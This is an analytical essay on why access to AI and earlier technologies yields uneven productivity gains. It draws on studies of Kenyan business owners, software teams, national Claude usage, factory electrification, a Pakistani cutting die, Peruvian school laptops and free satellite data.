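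Quick feedback and a well-defined task don't always narrow the gap, though. Programmers can usually test code within minutes, yet MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions evidence that the most experienced developers at Google benefit most from AI coding tools. They may use these tools for larger, less well-defined projects.

Some of the contrast between the studies may also come from what they measured. The number of problems solved per hour is an immediate result, and it doesn't show whether the software company made more money. The Kenyan study measured how much money the businesses made. A shop owner may have written a better advertisement in half the time and still lost money, because the shop didn't need advertising.

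The two studies differ in task, feedback, filtering and measure, so comparing them can't show which matters most. A better test would give every owner the adviser and randomly assign human coaches to half of them. David Holtz, who co-wrote the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests coaches can help people use AI advice. If coaching removed the weaker performers' losses, poor judgement would probably be the cause. If small cash grants worked better, a lack of money would be the more likely cause.

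A hospital could see both patterns. A model that marks possible tumours on scans resembles the customer-support tool, because its developer can train it on cases that experts have already judged, and it would probably help junior radiologists most. A model that advises managers on how to shorten waits is closer to the Kenyan adviser, and waits might grow longer at a badly run hospital that followed its advice.

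### How far the results apply to newer models

All three studies used AI that was out of date by late 2026. The customer-support tool was older than ChatGPT, the Kenyan adviser used a model from early 2023, and the novices used models from mid-2025. With current models, the gains and losses would probably differ in size and could even reverse.

Better models should give fewer unsuitable suggestions. In the formula above, this raises $q$ most for people who can't tell good advice from bad. If an owner's chance of acting on a suitable idea rose from 10% to 60%, a 7% loss would become an 8% gain. An owner who already chose well 80% of the time could gain at most six more percentage points. Better advice could therefore narrow the gap that the GPT-4 adviser widened.

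But good advice also depends on information that training can't supply. The milk seller's adviser had no way to tell whether people on that street wanted yoghurt, and even a much better model would need someone to provide that information. A better model could prompt the owner for more information or analyse the shop's accounts, which might help weaker performers most if they don't know which details matter.

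Newer AI systems can carry out tasks as well as give advice. If a system set a shop's prices itself, the owner's judgement would matter less and the system's more. In an earlier test described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small vending business in its office, and the model lost money by selling items below cost and giving others away. Later models may do better, but owners would still have to decide how much to leave to them.

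The laboratory trial's results are the least safe to extend to newer models. Even for the models tested, they were compatible with a doubling of success rates on a typical task, so they provide little reassurance about more capable ones. People also get better at using AI with practice. A larger trial with the same design could show how much the effect has changed, but it would need a group using the 2025 models so that researchers could separate the effect of better models from that of more experienced users.

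## What firms and countries do with the same models

Most trials of AI tools are small and use models that soon go out of date. Suppliers and employers have records that cover far more people and newer models, but these organisations did not get access at random, so their records are weaker evidence of AI's effects.

### From licence to use

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors. This gave them access to records that outsiders can't see, but OpenAI benefits if AI appears to be widely used. The study measured how much people used the product, not whether it made them more productive.

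Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew about sevenfold. For organisations that already had ChatGPT in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. These organisations therefore accounted for about half of the total growth, and a count of new licences would not show that part.

The product was changing while these organisations may have been learning to use it. Use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. If learning alone had caused this, the acceleration would have come later for organisations that joined later. A better model or new features could explain the timing. Newer models may also write longer answers, which would raise the total even if nobody asked more questions.

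Among listed American companies, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. There was also a gap within industries, where companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than others. Some non-adopters may use a rival's AI, and a centrally managed product probably suits large organisations best. Among adopters, large companies used ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee than smaller ones did.

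Chatterji and colleagues also used what companies had spent on administration, sales and other overheads by 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as a rough measure of investment in organisation. Companies that had spent more per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 and 2025. This supports the view that institutions matter, because the difference in spending existed before anyone had access. But without technology companies and other research-heavy sectors, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. It also doesn't show which companies benefit from AI.

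Among employees who used ChatGPT, early-career workers sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average user at the same company, while managers and executives sent fewer. Junior staff didn't necessarily get the most value, since one question from an executive might affect a large investment.

Finance staff asked the model more about accounts and tax, and engineers were more likely to use it to find errors in code. But writing, technical work and drafting messages made up much of the traffic in every industry, so companies were mostly asking for the same kinds of help, at least in categories this broad. If their results differ, how they use the answers may matter more than what they ask.

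### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI coding tools.

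By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 in early 2025. Some of the rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used the same kind of before-and-after comparison as the customer-support study. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the levels of use reached by April 2026. Other methods also find increases, but their estimates of the average effect since adoption range from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

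A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but roughly doubled after nine months of use. Developers may have become better at using the tools, or the tools may have improved. The researchers looked at three of the models that Anthropic released during the period, but couldn't separate the two explanations. Another date they tested, in August 2025, appeared to have as large an effect as the three releases, so the estimates for the releases may only reflect a general rise over the year.

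Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Either way, a company with mostly old code might gain much less from the same AI licence, even if its developers were just as good.

Senior and junior engineers at this company gained by similar amounts. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions, but the study found that experienced developers gained most, according to He and colleagues. A company with generous budgets and established procedures may help its junior staff more than they could help themselves, but this is only a guess.

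### How the company dealt with the extra code

Total pull requests grew faster than output per developer because more developers were contributing. The number of code reviewers grew much less.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (index) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (index) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
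| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 by April 2026. Those that a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while those that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. If the company had still required human comments on 39% of pull requests, those 65 would have limited the total to about 167, an increase of 67% instead of 210%.

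The company avoided this limit by relaxing its own standards for human review. A hospital may not be able to do the same if the law requires a doctor to approve each report. The same model could then produce far more draft reports without shortening patients' waits.

So far there is no sign of a sudden fall in code quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and AI-written code did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. But He and colleagues could not measure whether the code will be hard to maintain, or how many defects have gone unnoticed. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to approval, so some of the time saved in writing code was lost in review.

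The extra output also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. A company with a fixed budget might have stopped increasing its spending much earlier, in which case the price of compute would limit use even where everyone has a licence.

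### From code to released software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond pull requests, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less likely.

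The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related code changes.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

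Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the percentage increase in releases was a sixth of the increase in commits. Because a release can contain any number of commits, these figures don't show what share of the extra commits reached release.

The comparison is also slightly unfair. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%, or about 32% together. It is fairer to compare that with the 140% increase in commits from those two kinds of tool, about 23% of which reached release.

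Both percentages count releases without measuring how large or useful each one is. The data come from public repositories, so they exclude software that companies build for themselves or keep private. The release figures also cover only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool. Of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters in the analysis of commits, only 2,800 were in the analysis of releases. If AI let some of the others release software for the first time, the 30% figure excludes those releases. The study also follows developers for only about 30 weeks after adoption, which may be too short for large projects.

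Demirer and colleagues think human work limits the gains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from earlier stages and the human effort needed to turn it into finished software. If AI multiplies output at one stage by $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

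Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which output at the next stage rises when output at the earlier stage rises by 1%, before AI changes anything. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Better code-writing models would then add very little unless they also helped with review, testing and the other human tasks.

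The estimate of 0.25 depends on how one interprets the gap between growth in lines of code and growth in releases. If developers use AI to write longer code for the same features, lines of code will grow much faster than releases even when reviewers have plenty of time. The formula also holds human effort constant, but developers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing. Companies can also move some review to AI, as the company in He and colleagues' study did.

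Even software that is released may go unused. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Although developers had much better tools, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may have been worse than earlier ones, or people may have had no time for more apps.

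### Why company accounts can hide an effect

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, examined whether companies that adopt AI earn more revenue per employee, as one might expect if AI makes them more productive. They studied 510 of the largest listed American companies from 2016 to 2025, using a language model to score each company's adoption from 1 to 5 based on what it wrote about AI in its annual report. In 2025, 11% of companies got the top score, meaning that AI was a core part of their business, and another 10% used AI in production.

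Yu and colleagues found no significant link between these scores and revenue per employee. They stress that their results are correlations. There are several ways in which AI could have raised productivity without producing a link:

- **Companies may adopt AI because they are in trouble.** Suppose a company's revenue per employee is about to fall by 5%, and it adopts AI, which raises it by 5%. Its accounts will show no change. Yu and colleagues compare each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies but not this problem.
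- **Successful companies may hire more people.** If AI lets a company raise its revenue by 20% and it hires 20% more staff to handle the growth, revenue per employee stays the same.
- **The scores may be wrong.** Suppose AI raises revenue per employee by 5%, but a fifth of the companies that seem to have adopted it haven't, and a fifth of the others have. The measured difference between the groups would be only 3%.
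- **Gains and losses may cancel out.** This seems to have happened among the Kenyan businesses.

Some evidence supports the last of these. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022, using patents to measure how far AI was already part of each company's technical field. Companies with strong AI capabilities gained more in fields where AI was well integrated, and little in fields that were not ready for it. For example, early attempts to discover drugs with AI struggled partly because biological data were scattered or hard to obtain.

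According to Zeng and colleagues, these differences came mainly from progress outside the company, especially academic research. A drug company in 2016 with all the chips it wanted and excellent engineers could still have had to wait for others to create the data. But the study mostly predates ChatGPT, and current language models may need less preparation in each field.

Yu and colleagues did find a link with profits. Outside the technology sector, companies testing AI had profit margins nearly 3 percentage points lower than companies without it, while those that had integrated it deeply had margins about 13 points higher. This looks like the J-curve, in which companies pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. But only 19 non-technology companies reached the top score, and the early dip was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for trends within each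 sector. Profitable companies can also afford more AI, so the higher margins may have come first.

### Use across countries

Differences between countries are larger than most differences between companies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country scores 1 if its people use Claude as much as the average.

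| Country | Use of Claude relative to population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| United States | 3.6 |
| Germany | 1.8 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

Countries with 1% higher income per working-age person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich uses it about five times as much per person. Appel and colleagues suggest several reasons besides income, including internet connections, regulation, trust in AI and the number of people who work at desks.

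A low score could mean that people can't get Claude or that they can but don't use it. Suppose two countries both score 0.2. In one, only a fifth of people can get Claude, and they use it as much as the world average. In the other, everyone can get it, but only a fifth use it. Cheaper subscriptions or better internet connections might quickly raise use in the first country but not in the second.

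Some people clearly lack access. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so low use there is weak evidence that Chinese workers wouldn't want it. Claude has a free version, so price is a less complete barrier, but it still limits heavy use. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.4% of a $60,000 annual income and 12% of a $2,000 one. Anthropic's business customers do not seem very sensitive to price, according to Appel and colleagues, but these companies could already afford to pay.

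Language can be a barrier even for people with an account. If a model writes poorly in someone's language, that person gets a worse tool than an English speaker with the same subscription. Only the developer can do much about this, so it is closer to a lack of access than to a lack of interest. The figures don't show how much of the gap between countries is due to language.

People in every American state can buy the same product at the same price and use it in English, but a state at the 75th percentile still uses Claude 2.3 times as much per person as one at the 25th. Large gaps can therefore arise without any difference in what the supplier offers. For countries, the same ratio is 5.1. This wider gap may come from barriers to access, but countries also differ much more than American states do in schooling and types of work.

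These figures cover only Claude, and people in a country that scores low may prefer a rival model. The figures are also from 2025, and the gaps may have changed since.

### Different tasks and unequal gains

What people use Claude for also varies by country. More than half of its use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Countries with high use per person had a wider mix of tasks, including more education and science. India has a large software industry, so its users may be asking for help with their work. Programmers tend to try new tools early, and people in other jobs may follow later.

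People in countries where Claude use is low were more likely to give it a whole task, whereas people in high-use countries more often worked through a task with it or used it to learn. This remained true after Appel and colleagues accounted for differences in the mix of tasks between countries. They don't know why, but suggest that early users everywhere may prefer to delegate. If so, the difference would shrink as more people in low-use countries start using Claude.

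Appel and colleagues worry that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. That depends on what each use is worth. Suppose one country is ten times as rich per person as another and uses AI five times as much per person. If each use is worth the same amount of money in both countries, the richer country gains five times as much per person but only half as much relative to its income, so the relative gap narrows. If each use instead saves the same amount of working time, it is worth ten times as much in the richer country, where wages are ten times as high. The richer country then gains five times as much relative to its income, and the gap widens.

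## What earlier technologies and data releases did once access arrived

Firms have used current AI tools for only a few years, so it is too early to tell whether those that gained little will catch up. Older technologies have had decades to take effect. In some cases, a new machine, cable or set of data also reached some people before others for reasons that had little to do with their ability, which makes it easier to separate the effect of access from the effect of ability.

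### Electric motors in old factories

In the 1980s economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that electricity had been slow too. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

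Limited access explains part of the delay in switching to electricity. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) find that the shift gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities cut their prices substantially in real terms. But they attribute the slow start largely to existing factories, which still worked and were not worth replacing.

Suppose two factory owners can buy electricity at the same price. A steam-driven factory costs 100 a year to run and an electric one costs 80, but a new factory of either kind costs another 30 a year for the building and machines. An owner with a working steam factory keeps it, because replacing it with an electric one would raise the yearly cost from 100 to 110. An owner who has to build a factory anyway chooses electricity, because a new electric factory would cost 110 a year and a new steam one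 130.

Many owners of old factories did buy motors, but used them in a way that changed little. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners often added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. Under the later system, unit drive, each machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930. Devine thinks the energy it saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from their workers and equipment.

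Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order they were used. Materials moved through it faster, and the owner could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

The gains from electrification were large when they came. In American manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from each dollar of capital.

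They also had other things in common besides electricity. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Companies became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Investment in new factories was also high. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and the new labour market together, but their figures can't show how much either would have done alone.

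Factories clearly needed cheap power to adopt unit drive, but a manufacturer with unlimited free electricity in 1905 would probably have used most of it to turn old line shafts.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguish a technology's *adoption lag*, the number of years between its invention and its arrival in a country, from its *intensity of use*, how much the country uses it after it arrives. The word "access" tends to blur this distinction. They estimate both measures for 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, in up to 139 countries.

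They rarely have a record of the day a technology arrived, so they work it out from the shape of a curve. In simplified form, the equation for a technology invented in year $\tau$ is

$$\ln\frac{\text{use}}{\text{national income}} = \text{intercept} + \text{trend} + b\,\ln(t - \tau - D) + \text{other terms}$$

Here $t$ is the current year, $D$ is the adoption lag, and the other terms adjust for wages and for conditions that affect all technologies in a period. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. If telephone use is still rising steeply in one country and has levelled off in another, telephones probably reached the first country later. The intercept measures intensity, because it shows how high the curve is once it has flattened.

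The lag averages 42 years overall, but it fell from 130 years for spinning machines to 6 for the internet. The table uses Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends to estimate values for technologies invented in three different years. "The West" means 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Year of invention | Typical lag in the West | Typical lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
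| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

Other countries used to get a new technology about four decades after the West did. By 1983 the lag was about three years, but the gap between them and the West in how intensively they used new technologies had widened.

The widening trend is more informative than any single percentage. Comin and Mestieri give 47% as the average intensity outside the West, but their table suggests that this average includes the Western countries. Without them it would be about 36%. The measure adjusts for income and wages, and is scaled by its effect on productivity, so 36% doesn't mean that people used a technology 36% as much. In the model, a country with 1% higher intensity gets about 4.6% more output from the technology.

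Average income in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using Comin and Mestieri's estimates of lags and intensity reproduces about three-quarters of this widening. In the model, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820 if intensity had not diverged. Late arrival accounts for about half of the widening in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth century shrinking lags alone would have narrowed the gap.

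These are simulations that depend on the assumed shape of the curves. Only 65% of the country-technology pairs gave estimates that Comin and Mestieri considered plausible and precise enough to use. When they changed several assumptions, the lags still converged and intensity still diverged.

Arrival in a country is a very weak form of access, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that access decides the outcome. A country can have telephones when only a few offices in the capital do. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged, but the possible causes they mention include taxes, interest groups that restrict a technology, a shortage of roads for trucks, and lack of credit. A shortage of roads is a missing complement, while a heavy tax on trucks or a bank that won't lend to a haulage company is closer to a lack of access. Their results show that arrival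 was not enough, but not whether price or skill was the main obstacle.

AI models seem to fit the same pattern. People in both Nigeria and Singapore could use Claude in 2025, soon after its release, but use relative to population was 23 times as high in Singapore.

### A cutting die that few firms used

An experiment in the Pakistani city of Sialkot isolated one of the many obstacles that a national average can hide. About 135 firms there make 30 million footballs a year. Workers cut the panels by pressing a metal die through sheets of artificial leather. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a die that cuts more pentagons from each sheet, so less leather is wasted.

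The die cuts a firm's total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry with average profit margins of 8%, and it requires almost no other changes to production. In May 2012 the researchers gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected these firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how the idea spread to others.

Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms given the die had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The die evidently worked, because one of the largest firms in the city, which had not received a free one, bought 40.

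When the researchers asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was that employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning. A cutter who takes 10% longer over each piece earns about 9% less per hour, while the owner keeps everything saved on leather. Some cutters told owners that the die was no good. The large firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

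In September 2013 Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second lottery among the firms that had been given the die and were still in business. They reminded all of these firms of the die's benefits. At each firm in one group, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, if they could show the owner that they had mastered the die.

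| Firms not yet using the die | Number | Adopted within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 13 | 0 |
| Reminder, explanation and bonus | 13 | 5 |

The numbers are small, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If five of the 26 firms had been going to adopt the die anyway, all five would have ended up in the bonus group only about 2% of the time. It is harder to separate the effect of the bonus from that of the conversation that went with it, because owners in that group also learned why their workers might be resisting. Atkin and colleagues argue that drawing owners' attention to the die was not enough to explain the result.

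The median firm would save about $413 a month with the die, so it could have recovered the $270 in bonuses in about three weeks. Owners either didn't think of changing how they paid people or didn't think it was worth the trouble.

This case fits poorly with two of the views. Access was free and the technology worked, but most firms didn't use it, and skill doesn't explain which firms did. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the research, reports no clear relationship between adoption and the ability of workers and managers, the size of the firm, or the quality of its footballs. The missing complement was a pay scheme, and at some firms paying two people a month's wages was enough to substitute for it.

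A hospital that pays radiologists per scan could run into the same problem. If checking a model's marks slows the radiologists down at first, they lose money while the hospital benefits, and managers depend on them to say whether the model is any good.

### Laptops in Peruvian schools

People in Sialkot didn't use the technology they had. Pupils in rural Peru used their laptops from the One Laptop per Child programme, but did no better at school.

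Julián Cristia and colleagues studied 318 primary schools in which a lottery decided who received laptops. In the schools that received them, computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more in class and at home. After 15 months, the researchers found no effect on test scores in mathematics or language, and only inconclusive signs of improvement in general reasoning.

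If the J-curve applies to schools, 15 months may be too short for teachers to rebuild their lessons around the laptops. In 2024 Santiago Cueto, Cristia and others published a follow-up using ten years of official records from 531 schools. They found no significant effect on pupils' performance, on how many finished secondary school or on how many went to university. They also found some evidence that pupils in schools with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly.

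Pupils did become better at using computers. Their teachers received some training but did not become more skilled with the technology, and they used it little in class. Many of these schools also had no internet connection, so a laptop gave pupils access to much less than it would today.

The follow-up is good evidence that access doesn't always prompt people to develop the complements they lack. The schools had the laptops for years but never developed the teaching that might have made use of them. Schools don't lose pupils to a rival that uses laptops better, and a rural teacher has little to gain from redesigning every lesson, so there was little of the pressure that eventually changed American factories. By the end, the laptops were also old, and some had presumably broken.

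### Fast internet in Norway and Africa

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, studied a Norwegian government programme that extended broadband across the country. Because funding was limited, it reached some places years before others. If the order had little to do with how local firms were already doing, comparing early and late places shows the effect of broadband.

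With broadband, skilled workers became more productive and did better in the labour market, while unskilled workers did worse on both counts. Akerman and colleagues favour the explanation that broadband helps people do work that needs judgement and replaces people who do routine tasks, though they call their evidence for this suggestive.

This, like the losses of the weaker Kenyan business owners, doesn't fit the simplest form of Toyama's amplification thesis. But an unskilled worker in Norway, unlike a Kenyan owner, could lose out without using the technology at all, because an employer with broadband may need fewer people for routine work. Teaching that worker to use the internet better would not necessarily help.

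The economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found a more encouraging result in Africa, where faster internet increased employment. When undersea internet cables reached the coast around 2010, places on the existing network of land cables got much faster connections, while places further from it did not. Hjort and Poulsen compared how employment changed in the two kinds of place, using three datasets from 12 countries. They estimate that faster internet raised a person's chance of having a job by about 3% to 13%, depending on the dataset. Most of the growth was in skilled occupations, but less educated people also gained. In the countries with suitable data, more firms opened, and existing ones became more productive and exported more.

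This would be an impressive effect for a cable, since nobody had to redesign schools or retrain workers first. The gains did depend on existing land cables.

However, David Roodman re-examined the study in 2024 and found that most of the results were fragile. They changed when he used a different method to locate the people surveyed, and when he changed how close to a cable a place had to be to count as connected. Hjort and Poulsen had used a narrow band around each cable, and Roodman saw no clear technical reason for it. Much of the survey data was too imprecise to show whether somebody lived inside the band. It is still plausible that fast internet created jobs in Africa, but the study is now much weaker evidence that it did.

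Even the original figures are compatible with the Norwegian ones. In both places, skilled work grew most. The results differ for people with less education, who may well do better where fast internet brings in new firms than where it mainly changes how existing firms divide up their work.

### Satellite images and police video

Data can also be the missing input. In 1972 NASA launched the first Landsat satellite. Landsat satellites photograph the Earth's surface in frames about 185 kilometres across, and the United States government sold the images cheaply to anyone who wanted them. The images show features such as long fault lines, which help geologists decide where to look for gold.

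Landsat images reached some regions later than others because of how NASA ran the satellite and because clouds spoiled some of the first pictures. Abhishek Nagaraj, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used these accidental delays to compare regions that already had good images with similar regions that did not. The images nearly doubled the rate of important gold discoveries. New entrants' share of discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%.

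If the total exactly doubled, for every ten discoveries before the images there were 20 afterwards. Discoveries by new entrants rose from one to five, and those by established companies rose from nine to 15. Both groups gained from the free data, but the gain was proportionally much larger for companies that couldn't have afforded to survey a region themselves.

Pearl's two probabilities give very different pictures of the same result. Suppose 1% of regions have a discovery in some period without images and 2% have one with them:

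$$\text{necessity} = \frac{0.02 - 0.01}{0.02} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{0.02 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

Half of the gold discoveries in mapped regions would not have happened without the images, at least not in that period. But mapping another hundred regions would produce only about one more discovery, because most places have no gold. The images may have made some discoveries happen sooner rather than adding to the total, since the gold would still have been there to find later.

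Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied government data that isn't available to everyone. Chinese facial recognition companies often work for the police, and a contract can give them access to huge amounts of surveillance video. The researchers collected records of these contracts, measured how much video each police force could gather, and counted the software the companies later registered.

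A company that wins a police contract also gets money and a useful connection, so comparing winners with losers would not isolate the effect of the data. The researchers instead compared contracts with police forces that had a lot of video to contracts with forces that had little. After the data-rich contracts, companies developed substantially more software, both for the state and for commercial customers such as shops and banks. A company can use the same data, or a model trained on it, for both.

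This case is the closest to modern AI, because the input was training data and the product was a trained model. It supports the view that control of an input shapes what people make. But police forces with more cameras may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be more demanding customers, and a company might learn more from working for them. The researchers tested several explanations of this kind and concluded that the data mattered.

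The Chinese government kept much more control than the US government did. Anyone could buy a Landsat image, and newcomers gained the most. Chinese police video went only to companies that worked for the police, so the state could decide which AI companies to strengthen.

### Where the complements were already in place

The table sorts the individual cases by what people needed in addition to access.

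| What arrived | What else people needed | Was it there? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in American factories | Factories designed for it | Not until owners rebuilt | Large gains, after decades |
| Cutting die in Sialkot | Pay that didn't penalise its use | At very few firms | Little use until the bonus |
| Laptops in Peru | Lessons built around them | Mostly not | Computer skills, but no better schooling |
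| Broadband in Norway | Skilled workers | At some firms | Gains for skilled workers, losses for others |
| Undersea cables in Africa | Land cables, and firms ready to expand | In some places | More jobs, though the evidence is disputed |
| Landsat images | Geologists, drilling equipment and investors | Yes | Nearly twice as many gold discoveries |
| Police video in China | Software engineers and customers | Yes | More commercial software |

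Access had the largest and fastest effects where an industry lacked only one input. Gold companies already knew how to drill and how to sell gold, and the images showed them where to start. Facial recognition companies had engineers and customers but too few photos of faces. The compute view and the skills view both predict this pattern, but they differ over how often chips or models are the missing input.

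The third column, like capacity in Toyama's formula, is easy to fill in once you know the fourth. Two cases mostly avoid this problem. Akerman and colleagues could sort workers by education without looking at how broadband affected them. Atkin and colleagues had a stronger test, because they randomly chose which firms received the missing complement. In the other cases the explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by supplying the complement.

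The complements also varied widely in the time and money they required. Replacing America's steam-driven factories took decades, while the problem in Sialkot could be worth fixing for $270. Where the missing complement is cheap and people haven't noticed it, access may look useless for a year or two and then suddenly bring benefits.

These seven cases were chosen for their contrasting results, so they don't show how often access works. They also provide little evidence about refusing access, because in all of them somebody gained an input. Taking an input away from people who have built their work around it could have quite different effects.

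### More of the same work, or different work

The cutting die and the laptops had the least effect, and in both cases the rest of the work carried on as before. The die was meant to let cutters make the same footballs with less waste. Teachers gave much the same lessons to children who now had laptops. Electricity raised productivity only a little while it turned the old drive shafts, and much more once manufacturers changed the layout of their factories.

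The data releases changed who did the work as well as how much work got done. Landsat images brought new companies into gold exploration, and probably led established ones to look in different places. In Norway, broadband seems to have moved work away from people doing routine tasks. A study that measures only total output can easily miss these changes. Suppose a model lets analysts at one firm write 20% more reports, and lets analysts at another write the same number as before but on questions they couldn't previously answer. Counting reports would show a gain only at the first firm.

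An input probably steers people more when it has fewer uses. Video of faces is useful for little besides training facial recognition systems, so a government that gives it to companies is also choosing what kind of AI they will build. Electric power can run a loom or a printing press, and the utility that sells it has little influence over which. Advanced chips are more like electricity. A government that gives a university more chips makes AI research more likely but leaves the choice of project almost completely open. A specialised dataset, or a model trained to do one thing well, would narrow that choice much more.

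### When the technology can do some of the complementary work

None of these inputs could do the complementary work needed to make it useful. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, and a laptop in 2010 couldn't detect that a pupil was stuck on fractions and plan a lesson for her. People had to do that work, and many of the delays came from how long it took or from nobody having a reason to do it. A current AI model can draft a factory layout or tutor a child, so AI might take far less time to have its effects than the history of electricity suggests.

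Whether AI can supply the complement a technology needs depends on what that complement is. Sialkot's cutters could mislead owners because the owners didn't know how much leather the die saved. An owner with a good AI system could have fixed that by measuring the waste in an afternoon and asking the system why the workers objected. But a model's advice doesn't settle a conflict over who gets the savings. The owner would still have to agree to pay people differently, and the cutters would still have to trust that the piece rate wouldn't fall later.

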